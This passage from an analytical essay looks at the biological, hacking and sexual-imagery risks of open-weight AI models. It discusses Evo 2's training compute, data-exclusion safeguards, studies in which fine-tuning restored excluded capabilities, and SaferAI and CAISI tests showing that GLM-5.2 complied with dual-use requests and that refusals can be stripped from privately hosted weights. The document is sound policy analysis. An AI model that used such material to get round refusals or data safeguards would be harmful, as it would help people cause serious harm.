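Two kinds of AI matter for biological risk. A general chatbot might explain a technique or correct a mistake, which would most help people with little training. A specialised biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences and predicts or designs new ones. Researchers use such models to study disease and develop medicines. Few people without laboratory skills could use one effectively.

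A model specialised in biology can be small because it needs no parameters for unrelated subjects such as French grammar or chess. Its vocabulary is also small, since DNA has four letters and most proteins are built from 20 amino acids. Size is a poor guide to the model's hazard, which depends on the sequences it has learned from and what a skilled user could do with its output.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners published in 2025, is a useful example because it is among the largest models of this kind. It learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training took

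6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A version with 7 billion parameters, which would fit on a gaming graphics card, took about a twentieth as much as that. These figures don't show that Evo 2 is dangerous, but a threshold based on operations would exempt a dangerous model of the same size along with the harmless ones.

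President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ operations compared with 10²⁶ for most other models. The full Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a separate threshold for biology relies on size, so it would treat a model of plant genes like a model of human viruses.

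The idea of a capability lag also fits these models badly. Academic groups often publish a specialised model's weights along with the paper, as Evo 2's developers did, so there may be no closed model for the public to catch up with. The lag protects people only if the first group to build a hazardous model withholds it.

Delaying release by months helps less in biology than in software. Companies that make DNA to order can improve their checks on customers and sequences fairly soon, while new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. But the possible harm in biology is far greater. In the earlier worked case, six months of waiting deprived the public of 30 units of benefit. If the possible harm were 100,000 units, a 0.03% chance that the wait would prevent it would justify waiting. A developer of a promising medical tool would estimate a much larger loss from waiting, and nobody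 can measure such a small probability with confidence.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than disinformation. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, which let them publish the weights without relying on refusal training that someone might remove.

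The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and performed no worse on unrelated subjects. Knowledge removed after training is far easier to restore.

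Resistance on that scale would stop most casual users. It might not stop a team that has collected the missing material, though such a team may not need the model to explain it.

Excluding data from training looks less secure for models of DNA, because the missing data are often in public scientific databases. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training restored some of the capability Evo 2 lacked because of exclusion. The retrained model did only modestly better than chance on one test, so they showed that exclusion can be weakened, but not that the altered model would be useful for harm.

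Developers also have to find the hazardous data before they can remove it. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading models' datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of removing every instance, and that removal can weaken a model's useful abilities. A virologist working on a vaccine needs some of the same knowledge as somebody planning an attack. The overlap is even greater in hacking, because most customers have little use for a model that cannot write code, and the ability to write code well can also help people attack it.

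### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

Most developers of open models rely on refusals to prevent misuse, but GLM-5.2 shows that these can offer little protection. SaferAI tested it on hacking and on biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability and refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

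CAISI's results are more mixed. When its testers asked for help with 30 hacking tasks and stated an openly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most of them. When they asked it to develop working attacks in ten tasks without stating such a purpose, it refused none. These results are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks also left the purpose unstated. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested and less often than other Chinese ones.

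These results measure the models' willingness to answer more than the danger of their answers. CAISI scored how often and in how much detail the models answered biology questions, but didn't check whether the answers were right. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as compliance, even though it might set an attacker back. CAISI also describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone who hosts the model privately can remove its refusals altogether.

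SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading closed models in biology is more worrying than its finding about refusals. Z.AI can later add refusals to its own service, but it cannot remove knowledge from the copies people have downloaded.

### Sexual imagery

The harm from AI-generated sexual imagery is already widespread, and small open models are central to it. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People also put the faces of adults, mainly women, into sexual images without consent.

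The models involved are tiny compared with chatbots. Early versions of Stable Diffusion have about 1 billion parameters and run on an ordinary gaming computer. Users can specialise such a model with an add-on, a small file that changes the images it produces. Many add-ons produce a painting style or a cartoon character, while others reproduce a real person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched two popular model-sharing platforms for image models and add-ons made to depict identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 96% targeted women. Many descriptions signalled that the file was for making intimate images, although the platforms' terms prohibited such use. People could make such a model or add-on on a home computer from a small collection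 of photographs.

Those figures come from names, tags and descriptions, so they do not measure how many images people made or how many were sexual. One download might produce no images or thousands. The count also leaves out files that people share privately.

A file's obscurity gives its victims very little protection. The files average about 430 downloads each, too few to stand out in a list of popular models. But the targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and a file that depicts a private individual can do serious harm with a single download if the downloader knows the victim. Unlike an influence operation, which fails if it has only one reader, a fake picture may achieve all that its maker wanted when sent to one employer or one class of schoolchildren.

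The usual comparison with existing tools is misleading here for the same reason. Publishing an add-on that generates images of a particular woman makes her a new victim, even if thousands of similar files already exist and the underlying model is years old. The comparison makes more sense for a general image model. Withholding a slightly better one would deny abusers some realism, but they could keep using the versions they have.

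A delay therefore gives defenders little unless they use it to change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can weaken concepts such as violence or abuse inside a model, though people with the skill to fine-tune it can often reverse the change. Excluding data may also work less well for simple content like this than for biology. Sharing platforms have more influence over the add-ons. They can search for and remove files that name real people, and ban the uploaders. This would end the easy public supply, though private copies would remain.

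### The harms compared

The table has two rows each for cyberattack and biology, because ordinary hacking requires far less capability than developing new attacks, and a specialised biological model differs from a chatbot in size and availability.

| Harm | How large a model it needs | How soon an open model matches a closed one | What defenders can do with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Small for short posts, perhaps larger for unsupervised accounts | Good enough models are already public | Little, unless it lasts past a vote |
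| Ordinary hacking | Probably small enough to run locally | Good enough models are already public | Fix neglected weaknesses, which they could do without a delay |
| Developing new attacks on major software | Hundreds of billions of parameters in 2026 | About four to seven months | Find and repair flaws, as fast as maintainers can work |
| Biology, with a chatbot | Large for the best advice | A few months, by SaferAI's account | Improve checks on DNA orders; vaccines take longer |
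| Biology, with a specialised model | Can be under 10 billion parameters | Often no wait, because developers publish the weights | The same, if the developer withholds the model or excludes hazardous data |
| Sexual imagery | About 1 billion parameters, plus a small add-on | Public since 2022 | Little through delay; platforms can remove add-ons |
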